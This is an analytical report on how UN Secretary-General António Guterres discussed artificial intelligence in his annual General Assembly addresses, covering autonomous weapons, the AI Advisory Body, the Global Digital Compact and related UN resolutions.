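# António Guterres on artificial intelligence in his General Assembly speeches, 2023–2025

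## The Secretary-General's annual address and what Guterres said about AI before 2023

António Guterres is the ninth Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), the head of its staff and its chief public representative. Every September he addresses the General Assembly, where each of the 193 Member States has one vote, and he mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in every address from 2017 to 2025. In the early years he usually gave it a sentence or two in a list of other worries. From 2023 on he discussed it at greater length, described it in darker terms and asked governments to build institutions to deal with it. The Assembly created two of them in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it.

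Guterres was prime minister of Portugal from 1995 to 2002 and later spent ten years as the UN's High Commissioner for Refugees. He became Secretary-General in January 2017, and his second term ends on 31 December 2026. He has a background in engineering and tends to mention it when discussing technology, as he did in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017).

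### The address and its audience

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires the Secretary-General to report to the General Assembly each year on the UN's work, and he presents that report in his September address. The address has its own agenda item just before the general debate, the week of speeches by heads of state and government, so strictly it is not part of the debate. In the United Nations' *4th plenary meeting* (2020), the official record for 22 September 2020, the Assembly's President opens item 115, the annual report, gives Guterres the floor, thanks him, and only then moves to item 8, the general debate. Few people observe this distinction, and even the United Nations' own English text of the 2022 address is titled *Secretary-General remarks at the Opening of the General Debate* (2022).

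Guterres's annual addresses from 2017 to 2022, beginning with the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2017), are each between 1,700 and 3,000 words long by a rough count. That is about fifteen to twenty-five minutes at the podium, of which two sentences on AI take up perhaps fifteen seconds.

Guterres switches between English, French and Spanish during his annual address. He spoke some of the lines most important to this report in French, and their familiar English wording is a translation.

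### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Under the Charter, the Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer. He runs the secretariat, carries out what Member States ask of him, and may draw the Security Council's attention to anything he thinks threatens international peace. He has no vote and cannot make law. Governments would have to create and fund any new UN agency. Binding rules on AI would normally need a treaty negotiated by governments, and it would bind only those that joined. The Security Council can bind every Member State, but only on peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The Secretary-General can appeal to AI developers but cannot regulate them as governments can.

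That leaves him the power to convene meetings, make proposals, appoint advisers and speak, and his early addresses include examples of each. Guterres (2017), in *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, mentioned a board of advisers on mediation that he had set up himself and announced the week before. In the same speech he thanked the Assembly for approving a UN Office on Counter-Terrorism, which he had only been able to propose. A year later he told leaders that he had set up a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July and would hold a climate summit the following September. The same limits later applied to AI, where he could appoint a group of advisers himself but had to ask for an agency or a treaty.

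### 2017 and 2018: jobs, the social fabric and weapons

Guterres built his first address around seven threats. AI came under the sixth, the "dark side of innovation", after cyber war and the dark web and just before genetic engineering. He said in French that AI could stimulate development and spectacularly improve living conditions, but could also have a dramatic effect on labour markets, world society and the social fabric. The better-known English version, which the news agency IPS published under his name as *We are a World in Pieces* (Guterres, 2017), describes AI as a "game changer". It also differs in substance, with "global security" where the French has "la société mondiale" (world society). People listening to the French did not hear him connect AI with security that morning, though the English interpreter may well have been reading from the prepared translation. Guterres has since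 treated the English version as his own, and he quoted it to delegates in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

He then switched to Spanish to say what should be done. He said that governments and international organisations were not ready and that traditional forms of regulation no longer worked. He called for new strategic thinking, ethical reflection and regulation, and offered the UN as the forum where states, civil society, businesses and academics could discuss the issue. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News report by Johnson from July 2026, describes the 2017 remarks as "an early call for AI controls". That description is generous, because Guterres mentioned regulation but proposed no specific rule and asked for no new body.

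Guterres was still early to speak about AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in his 2023 address he said that, by his own count, only two other leaders had used the term in 2017. He repeated the point in Geneva three years later.

In his June 2017 message to the AI summit, Guterres said that developing countries could gain from AI but "face the highest risk of being left behind" (proceedings published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, 2017). He returned to this theme in his later Assembly speeches, but left it out of the AI passage in his September 2017 address.

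The 2018 address has the fullest treatment of AI before 2023. In *Address to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2018) skipped most of the usual survey of crises to concentrate on climate change and the risks of new technology. He began with the benefits, saying that AI was connecting people across languages, helping doctors make diagnoses, and could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He then warned that jobs would change or vanish while the number of young people looking for work kept growing, so retraining would have to happen on a scale nobody had tried, and governments might eventually have to consider a universal basic income. He also said that disinformation campaigns were polarising communities. Most of this concerned digital technology in general, and only the passage on war specifically treated AI as a danger.

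Its subject was lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. A drone qualifies if it finds a vehicle, identifies it as a target and fires, but not if it only flies itself to a location where a remote operator chooses the target and fires. States had not agreed on a legal definition in these years, and Guterres never offered a technical one. In 2018 he spoke of weapons "that can select and attack a target on their own", and his later descriptions expressed the same idea.

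He warned that such weapons could set off new arms races, and that reduced human oversight would make it harder to contain threats, stop a conflict escalating and comply with the laws of war and human rights law. He also called it "morally repugnant" that a machine might be left to decide whether a person dies. Better engineering might partly address the worries about escalation and law, but greater accuracy would not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should make that decision.

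Guterres used strong language, but he did not ask the Assembly for a ban. He said he was encouraged by ten possible guiding principles that a group of government experts had drawn up in Geneva the month before, and he called for more work to build trust.

Guterres called for a ban a few weeks later, in November 2018, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In the United Nations text of the speech, he described autonomous weapons as "politically unacceptable" and morally repugnant and said that they "should be banned by international law". He may have said so before. He also argued that technology moves so fast that everything has changed by the time governments have prepared, discussed, approved, ratified and implemented a convention. For most digital problems he therefore preferred platforms where governments, companies and scientists could agree on protocols and codes of conduct.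 He made an exception for autonomous weapons, for which he wanted a binding convention.

### 2019 and 2020: the Great Fracture

Guterres (2019), in *Address of UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres to the UN General Assembly*, mentioned AI once and did not mention autonomous weapons. He used a new phrase, the "Great Fracture", for his fear that the two largest economies would split the world into two rival halves. Each half would have its own dominant currency, its own trade and financial rules, "their own internet and artificial intelligence capacities", and its own military strategy. He did not name the United States and China, but the reference was clear. He said the risk "may not yet be large, but it is real".

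Guterres first used the phrase "Great Fracture" in an annual address in 2019, and his concern about AI that year differed from his earlier ones. In 2017 and 2018 he worried about what AI might do to workers, societies and soldiers. In 2019 he worried that rival powers might build separate AI systems, along with separate currencies and networks. That division could occur even if both blocs' AI systems were quite modest. His remedy was also general: a universal economy, respect for international law and strong multilateral institutions. On technology itself, he only pointed to the finished report of the digital cooperation panel and the "promise" of innovation.

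In September 2020 he spoke mostly about the pandemic, to a hall without its usual leaders, and again mentioned AI only once. He repeated his warning of a great fracture in nearly the same words, this time as part of an appeal to avoid a new Cold War, and added that a technological and economic divide would tend to become a military one. He had raised autonomous weapons with the Assembly that January, in a separate speech about "four horsemen" threatening the world's future. The fourth horseman was the dark side of the digital world, and CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the 'dark side of the digital world'*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, lists the spread of such weapons among the topics he covered. The September address briefly mentioned the fourth horseman again but not autonomous weapons.

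In 2020, Guterres also told the Assembly that the world did not need new bureaucracies. He said it needed existing institutions to work together and to include cities, businesses, scientists and civil society. He was speaking in Spanish about international cooperation in general, but the remark is relevant to what he asked for later.

### 2021 and 2022: a ban, and a sentence on democracy

Guterres returned to both earlier themes in his 2021 address. The United Nations' *Discorso del Segretario Generale all'Assemblea Generale* (2021), which contains the speech as he delivered it despite the Italian title, omits the phrase "Great Fracture" but repeats the argument that the world was creeping towards two sets of economic and technological rules and "two divergent approaches in the development of artificial intelligence". He said the result would be far less predictable than the Cold War.

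Later in the speech, in French and under the heading of the digital divide, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons for the first time in an annual address. In the English version given by Reaching Critical Will (2021), a disarmament group that tracks what leaders say at the Assembly, he said that the weapons can already choose targets and kill people without human interference, and that they "should be banned." In 2018 he had spoken of such weapons as a prospect. The Washington Times (2021) linked the heightened concern to a UN report, published earlier that year, on a Turkish-made drone used in Libya in March 2020. The report described a weapon that its operators could program to attack without a data link back to them. This is evidence of the drone's capabilities, but it does not show that a machine had picked out and killed someone by itself.

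Immediately after making the call, Guterres admitted that there was no consensus on how to regulate these technologies. The likely reason, going by the newspaper's account, is that more than two dozen countries had pushed for a total ban at a UN meeting in 2018, while the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom had said they would resist one. A Secretary-General can do little about such a split except repeat the call.

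In his 2021 address, Guterres still treated the digital divide as a matter of internet access, which half of humanity lacked, and he wanted everyone online by 2030. He said nothing about which countries had the computers, data and skills to build AI. He also promoted *Our Common Agenda*, his report with 90 recommendations for the UN's future. One of them was to hold a Summit of the Future, which became the occasion for a good deal of AI diplomacy in 2024.

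In 2022, Guterres cut his discussion of AI to one sentence. According to the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2022), the text as delivered, he said that AI "can compromise" the integrity of information systems, the media and democracy. The all-English version has the stronger "is compromising". The sentence was part of a list that also covered gene editing, cryptocurrency, social media, spyware and quantum computing, and he ended the list by saying that the world lacked even the beginnings of a global architecture to deal with any of it. In half a sentence in Spanish, he described autonomous weapons as an emerging threat to tackle, but he did not mention a ban.

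### No threat to humanity yet

In his 2022 address, Guterres also came closer than in any earlier one to saying that AI endangers humanity as a whole. He spoke of crises that "threaten the very future of humanity", among them wars, the climate emergency, the finances of poor countries and the lack of guardrails around new technologies, including AI. This only weakly supports reading him as saying that AI itself threatens humanity, since the only harm he attributed to it was damage to information and democracy. In 2017 he had warned of "incalculable" damage, but from irresponsible handling of a whole group of breakthroughs. In 2018 he named climate change and technology as the two great challenges of the moment, but he called climate change a direct existential threat and technology a source of new risks.

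By the autumn of 2022 Guterres had already raised many of his later themes, including jobs, disinformation, killer robots, a world split between two AI powers, and the UN as the place to discuss AI. He had not yet told the Assembly that poor countries risked being shut out of AI specifically, asked it for an institution devoted to AI, or suggested that the technology might be an existential danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks after the 2022 address, and generative AI quickly changed his tone. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the technology's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" (Daily Tribune, 2023).

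## The 2023 speech: a warning about generative AI and a promised advisory body

Guterres opened his address of 19 September 2023 with the flood that had just killed thousands of people in Derna, Libya, and devoted most of the speech to war, debt and the climate. He mentioned AI in four places and gave it more than a sentence only in the last.

Near the start, Guterres spoke of "existential threats" ranging from the climate crisis to "disruptive technologies". He did not name AI there, though it fits the description better than anything else in the speech. He later said the world was "inching ever closer" to a Great Fracture, a phrase he had used in 2019, and listed diverging strategies on AI among the signs. In the section on peace, he asked for "new governance frameworks" for emerging threats and mentioned AI and lethal autonomous weapons together, but did not repeat his 2021 call for a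 ban. He still ranked climate change first, calling it "the most immediate threat to our future".

The main AI passage is in the speech's section on human rights. It begins with "We must also face up to the looming threats" and ends with a promise of recommendations "by the end of this year". In the UN's English text, it is 325 of about 3,210 words, or a tenth of the speech. Guterres delivered the warnings in Spanish, then switched to English for the proposals. Much of the hall therefore heard the most dramatic line through an interpreter.

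### Dangers ahead and dangers already present

Guterres told the Assembly that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound on request, held much promise but might lead humanity "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". Julius Caesar started a civil war when he crossed the Rubicon river with his army in 49 BC, and crossing it now means taking a step that cannot be undone. Guterres did not say what that step would be. He had come closer to explaining it at a press conference on 12 June, where he called the possible removal of human agency "the central question" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). If AI developed that way, he said, it could become "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

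In September he added that even some developers of generative AI were asking for more regulation. He had introduced the threats as "looming", but said of many dangers of digital technology, "They are here." He said the digital divide was making inequality worse. AI was spreading and amplifying hate speech, disinformation and conspiracy theories on social media, which undermined democracy and fed real violence. Online surveillance and data harvesting were enabling human rights abuses on a mass scale. He said that companies and governments were far from finding solutions.

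Guterres mostly did not explain how the two kinds of danger are connected. Only one of his three present-day examples mentions AI, and it mainly describes the software that decides what social media users see, which is much older than ChatGPT. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous generative AI is. They are better evidence that governments had handled earlier digital technology badly, which is a reason to doubt that they would handle a more powerful technology well.

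He had made that connection openly two months before. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, used social media as his example of a technology with unforeseen consequences. People had built it to connect others, and it was now used to undermine elections and incite hatred. He concluded that the best approach would address existing problems while building the capacity to monitor and respond to future ones. That is sensible, but the two jobs need different tools. Privacy law and rules for social media platforms would do little about a model that escapes human control, and testing the most advanced models for safety would not do much to limit surveillance. Guterres did not say in September how one system of governance would manage both.

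### From "favourable" to "some have called for"

After the warnings, Guterres said in English, "We must move fast and mend things", a play on Facebook's old motto about moving fast and breaking things. He called for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology for governments to settle at the following year's Summit of the Future. He then cautiously raised the possibility of a new institution: "Some have called for consideration of a new global entity on AI". He said it could give Member States information and expertise, and that the UN was ready to host the discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States".

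Guterres had been warmer at the June press conference, when an Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI. He replied that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. When she asked him to expand, he praised the IAEA as a solid institution based on knowledge that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, a Reuters report, traces the idea to AI executives, including those at OpenAI, and notes that Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, supported it too.

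On 18 July he went further at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom convened. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting peacekeeping and aid operations, and that the way AI might interact with nuclear weapons and biotechnology was "deeply alarming". He urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. He also welcomed calls from some Member States for a new UN entity that would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

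By September, Guterres was describing the entity as "global" rather than as a UN body, had stopped mentioning monitoring, and was reporting other people's support for it rather than giving his own. He never explained these changes. They probably had more to do with his audience than with the expert group he was about to appoint. He was speaking to the governments that would have to create any agency and were preparing to negotiate the Compact, and open backing from him might have looked like an attempt to decide the matter for them. He may also have wanted to avoid prejudging the group's study of the options, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because he had announced the group in July, in the same speech in which he welcomed the new entity.

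### Three models for an AI institution

Guterres told the Assembly that the new entity might resemble, for example, the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He had named the same three bodies in July. He did not describe them or choose among them, although they do very different work.

IAEA inspectors check that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. A similar agency for AI would need the right to enter data centres and examine what developers were doing. According to The New Arab's summary, the agency OpenAI proposed could restrict the release of systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.

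In July, Guterres listed several things that make AI hard to govern, and they amount to a good criticism of this comparison. Powerful models were already available to the public, and private companies played a larger part than in almost any other strategic technology. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can also move around the world leaving very little trace. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so inspectors can't measure it the way they weigh uranium. OpenAI's proposal to track computing power could address this problem in part, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Tracking would work fairly well for new models at the frontier, but it would not help with models that have already spread or with later ones that reach the same abilities on less hardware. Nuclear inspectors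 also have a treaty to enforce, and no treaty limited AI in 2023.

ICAO sets common standards for civil aviation, such as those for aircraft safety and pilot licences. It has no inspectors who can ground an aeroplane. Governments write the standards into national law, and their own regulators apply them. Countries have a strong reason to comply, because others may shut out their airlines if they fall short. For AI, this would mean agreed tests that a model must pass before release, with each government responsible for the developers on its territory. Agreeing on those tests would be difficult because AI researchers had no agreed measure of a safe model, whereas aviation engineers had learned what makes an aircraft safe from a century of accidents. Enforcement would also be harder, because a country can stop an airline from landing, but people there can still use an unapproved model over the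 internet. ICAO's rules cover only civil aircraft, so an AI body with the same limits would leave out military AI, which was half of Guterres's concern in July.

The IPCC's scientists assess published research on climate change, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. The IPCC does not carry out inspections or set rules. A similar panel on AI could give governments a shared account of what the technology can do and how confident experts are about its risks. The model's obvious weakness is that it is slow. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and Guterres had told the Security Council that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Shorter, more frequent reports would fix that, but AI companies would still hold much of the relevant evidence and have no obligation to publish it.

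In September, Guterres described a body that would provide information and expertise, which is essentially the IPCC's job. That job requires neither inspectors nor binding standards, and governments that did not want a regulator could accept it most easily. The Scientific Panel that the Assembly created in 2025 is closer to this model than to the other two.

### What other leaders said

Several leaders discussed AI in the general debate that followed. US President Joe Biden spoke the same morning and said the technology carried both great potential and great peril. He wanted governments to make sure AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public.

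Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, devoted much of his speech on 22 September to AI. He argued that global regulation was falling behind the technology, that governments had to develop safeguards alongside it instead of afterwards, and that AI companies should not assess themselves. He agreed with Guterres about the urgency but had a different forum in mind, the AI Safety Summit that the UK would hold at Bletchley Park in November with a limited list of invited governments and companies. Dowden mentioned the UN as one of several places for cooperation, along with the G7, and did not ask for a new UN agency, even though Sunak had liked the idea in June. Guterres had already said that he would support the British summit and that the UN would "not be competing for summits".

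### The Advisory Body

Guterres could promise only an advisory body on his own authority. He told the Assembly that he would appoint a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence "this month" and that it would provide recommendations by the end of the year. He had told a UN conference in July that he was "planning to establish" it (Guterres, in *Urging Creation of Guardrails, Secretary-General Tells AI for Good Summit*). He first proposed such a body in 2020, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a report from the sustainable development think tank IISD.

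Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October, missing the September date by 26 days, and it held its first meeting online the next day. The number of candidates may explain some of the delay. According to draft slides in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a call for experts in August drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries.

Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. The list in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) includes a minister from the United Arab Emirates, two Chinese professors, the head of a Russian university's AI centre and a Franciscan friar. Five members worked for the technology companies Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, co-chaired the group. The company employees had relevant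 expertise, but they were also advising on the regulation of their own industry. The members' interests covered both halves of the September warning. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, and Nighat Dad ran a digital rights foundation in Pakistan.

At the launch, Guterres spoke more calmly than he had to the Assembly. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recalled watching a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak. He declined to discuss "a host of doomsday scenarios", since malicious use of AI could already damage trust in institutions and threaten democracy. He also warned that AI expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and countries, which could turn digital divides into "chasms". In his September speech, he had mentioned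 the digital divide but not who could build AI.

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December, 56 days after its launch and ten days before the deadline. Guterres therefore largely kept the second half of his promise. He had told the Assembly to expect "recommendations", but by October the UN was calling the first set preliminary and planning a final report for the summer of 2024. That report came out on 19 September 2024, exactly a year after the speech.

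The Advisory Body's interim report, thirty pages long according to Kaye's *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), did not settle on an institution either. It proposed seven functions for international AI governance, which the United Nations summarised in *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). These functions overlap with the work of all three of Guterres's models. Regularly assessing the state of AI resembles the IPCC's work, and harmonising standards resembles ICAO's. Monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and developing binding norms of accountability are closer to the IAEA's. Helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent has no real counterpart in any of the three. Listing functions first let the group postpone the most contentious question, how much power governments would give a new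 body.

### The 2026 target for autonomous weapons

In July, Guterres had asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a legally binding instrument prohibiting certain lethal autonomous weapons. He announced this deadline to the Security Council as part of the New Agenda for Peace, his policy paper on international security, but did not mention it in the September speech. The prohibition, as he described it, would cover weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in line with the laws of war. This is narrower than a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets. It might well exclude a missile defence system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets.

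States will not meet the target. They have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026, where supporters of a new treaty hoped to win a mandate to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report by the Guardian, says that more than 100 states wanted new law and that seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a binding treaty within a year. The attempt failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after Russia objected. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from the United States.

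The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will now run until 2028. Because the talks require consensus, the countries that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a treaty at the end. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties.

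## The 2024 speech: AI as an existential risk and the case for the UN as the forum

Guterres did not mention autonomous weapons in his next annual address, on 24 September 2024. Near the start he said that "new weapons" cast a dark shadow, but he did not say which ones. The omission is odd, because his own deadline for a treaty was only two years away. It may be partly because most of the documents he had come to praise dealt with civilian AI.

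Guterres built his 25-minute speech (UN Web TV, *UN Secretary-General Addresses General Debate, 79th Session*, 2024) around three "drivers of unsustainability". The first was impunity for governments that invade a neighbour or ignore a court ruling. The second was inequality between rich and poor, between men and women, and within institutions such as the Security Council, where no African country has a permanent seat. The third was uncertainty, which he said "two existential threats" made worse: the climate crisis and the advance of technology, particularly AI.

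The AI passage, from "The rapid rise of new technologies" to "AI a force for good", takes up 208 of about 2,470 words in the English text, or roughly 8%, slightly less than the year before. Guterres gave climate change more than twice as much space and was far more specific about it. He called for an 80% cut in advanced economies' energy emissions by 2035, a price on carbon, and a new climate plan from every country within a year. He set no deadline on AI and made no particular request of anyone about it.

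### What "existential" means in the speech

People who study AI risk usually call a risk existential if it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Guterres called AI an "unpredictable existential risk" but described nothing of that kind. He said that AI would change almost everything, from work and education to culture and politics. He asked whether it was taking the world towards freedom or conflict, sustainability or inequality, and whether it would make people better informed or easier to manipulate. He complained that a handful of companies "and even individuals" had amassed enormous power over AI with little oversight, and he warned of a divided world. He used a stronger term for AI than he had in 2023 but described more ordinary dangers. He did not mention extinction or machines escaping human control, which he had at least hinted at in 2023 with his line about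 the Rubicon.

The best support for calling AI an existential risk is the word "unpredictable". Guterres had put AI under uncertainty, among risks that threaten the future "in unknowable ways", and someone can reasonably think a technology might be catastrophic without knowing how. That would also explain why he phrased so much of the passage as questions. But not knowing where AI leads is a reason to study it and be careful, and does not by itself show that catastrophe is likely. He may also have used "existential" loosely, for anything that shakes the foundations of society. He had called climate change an existential threat since 2018, and when he paired AI with it he applied the same word to both. On either reading, the speech is weak evidence that he thought AI might wipe out humanity.

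His own experts on the UN AI Advisory Body were more guarded. In their final report, published five days earlier, they wrote that they had met people who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction", but that they did not know whether the utopian or the dystopian future was more likely. They concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks.

Of the dangers he raised, Guterres developed that of a divided world most fully. In 2019 he had presented separate AI systems as just one feature of the split, but in 2024 he treated AI as a possible cause. Without a global approach to managing it, he said, AI could lead to a Great Fracture with two internets, two markets and two economies, and "every country forced to pick a side". This is a reason to want a worldwide forum even if AI never threatens anyone's survival, and Guterres moved straight from this warning to the case for the UN.

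### The Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact

Two days before the address, governments at the Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement on reforming international cooperation, and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. In the AI passage of his speech, Guterres welcomed the Compact, two General Assembly resolutions and the recommendations of the Advisory Body he had appointed in 2023. He said that together they "can lay the foundations for inclusive governance of AI". He named the Pact only once in the speech, in French, when he argued for faster reform of the international financial system.

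Guterres had gone into the meeting on the Pact with three speeches ready, for approval, rejection or an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Russia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua had sponsored a last-minute amendment, which Russia proposed. The United Nations (2024) reported that it called for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and for giving priority to talks between governments, in effect playing down civil society and business. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes these as votes on the amendment itself, but in both accounts the amendment was not adopted.

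The Russian state news agency TASS listed the seven opponents as Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. The Assembly then adopted the Pact by consensus, and Russia distanced itself from both the Pact and the Compact. Russia could not block them because a majority in the Assembly can outvote an objector, which is not possible in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

The Compact covers digital technology broadly, and AI is the last of its five objectives. Governments agreed to set up a scientific panel within the UN to assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities, and to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance that would also include companies, researchers and civil society. They left the terms to later negotiations, which ended in August 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They also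 promised to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding, and urged technical standards bodies to work together. These political commitments carry no penalty for breaking them and do not require AI developers to test a model or disclose anything about it.

### The two resolutions

The United States led the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Fifty-five countries co-sponsored the draft in March, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. China had joined them by the time the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. The resolution encourages governments to promote testing before AI systems go into use, ways for outsiders to report faults, and labels for AI-generated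 content where feasible. In its firmest language, it calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Much of the rest is about helping poorer countries get access to the technology.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), an account in a legal journal, points out that the resolution creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiations and proposes no form of international governance. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, nonetheless told reporters that all 193 members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", which was a large claim for a resolution that only encourages action.

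China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. It deals with what this report calls the capacity gap between countries that have the computing power, data and skills to build AI and those that do not. It encourages richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories, technical help and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so a country that owns the technology can still refuse. It also asks the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

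More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese text, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Despite the US support, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips on the day the resolution passed. Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution supports a central role for the UN only in "international development cooperation", a much older and less contentious idea.

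Both resolutions exclude military AI.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, makes seven recommendations. Two are close to what governments agreed in the Compact: an independent scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, and a twice-yearly policy dialogue at the UN. The report also proposes an exchange where standards bodies would compare definitions and find gaps, since words such as "fairness" and "safety" have no agreed meaning in AI standards. To share the benefits of AI more widely, it recommends a network of training centres, a global fund, and common principles for AI training data. A small AI office in the UN secretariat would support all of this and report to the Secretary-General.

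The plan was modest. Its fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide" by providing shared computers, data and models to those who had no other way to obtain them. The experts noted that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models, though they called this a rough indicator. But they thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries computing power that even the richest companies struggled to get.

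The group's instructions allowed it to propose a new international agency in detail, but it declined. It reported that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that Member States had little interest in an expensive new organisation. That lack of interest might have settled the matter even if the evidence for an agency had been stronger. The experts said they might change their minds if they saw signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024, or the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state.

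The report acknowledges that AI is fast and hard to inspect, so a response that begins only when a threat appears may come too late. It proposes that the scientific panel watch for threats. But a panel can only give warning, and governments would then have to negotiate an agency from scratch. The report's own example suggests that this could be slow. It traces the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 94 years later.

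In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, a video message for the report's launch, Guterres said that he "fully" supported the recommendations and asked governments to "be bold". In his September 2024 address, he no longer mentioned the kind of agency he had favoured in June 2023, even as something others wanted.

### Does the global debate happen at the UN?

Guterres told the Assembly that the UN was "uniquely placed" to promote cooperation on AI. He then said, "The global debate happens here, or it does not happen."

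Taken literally, this was wrong. In October 2023 the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In May 2024 a second summit was held in Seoul, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN documents that Guterres welcomed in his speech were all non-binding.

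His claim is easier to defend if he meant that only the UN debate was *global*. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7 statement, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Those countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia.

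The report also says that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. That number means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The figure of 118 is more informative, but the group counted only initiatives that spanned several regions, so it left out work such as the African Union's consultations on an AI strategy for the continent. Many of the 118 countries were discussing AI, but they had no part in the agreements that the countries with most of the leading AI companies were making.

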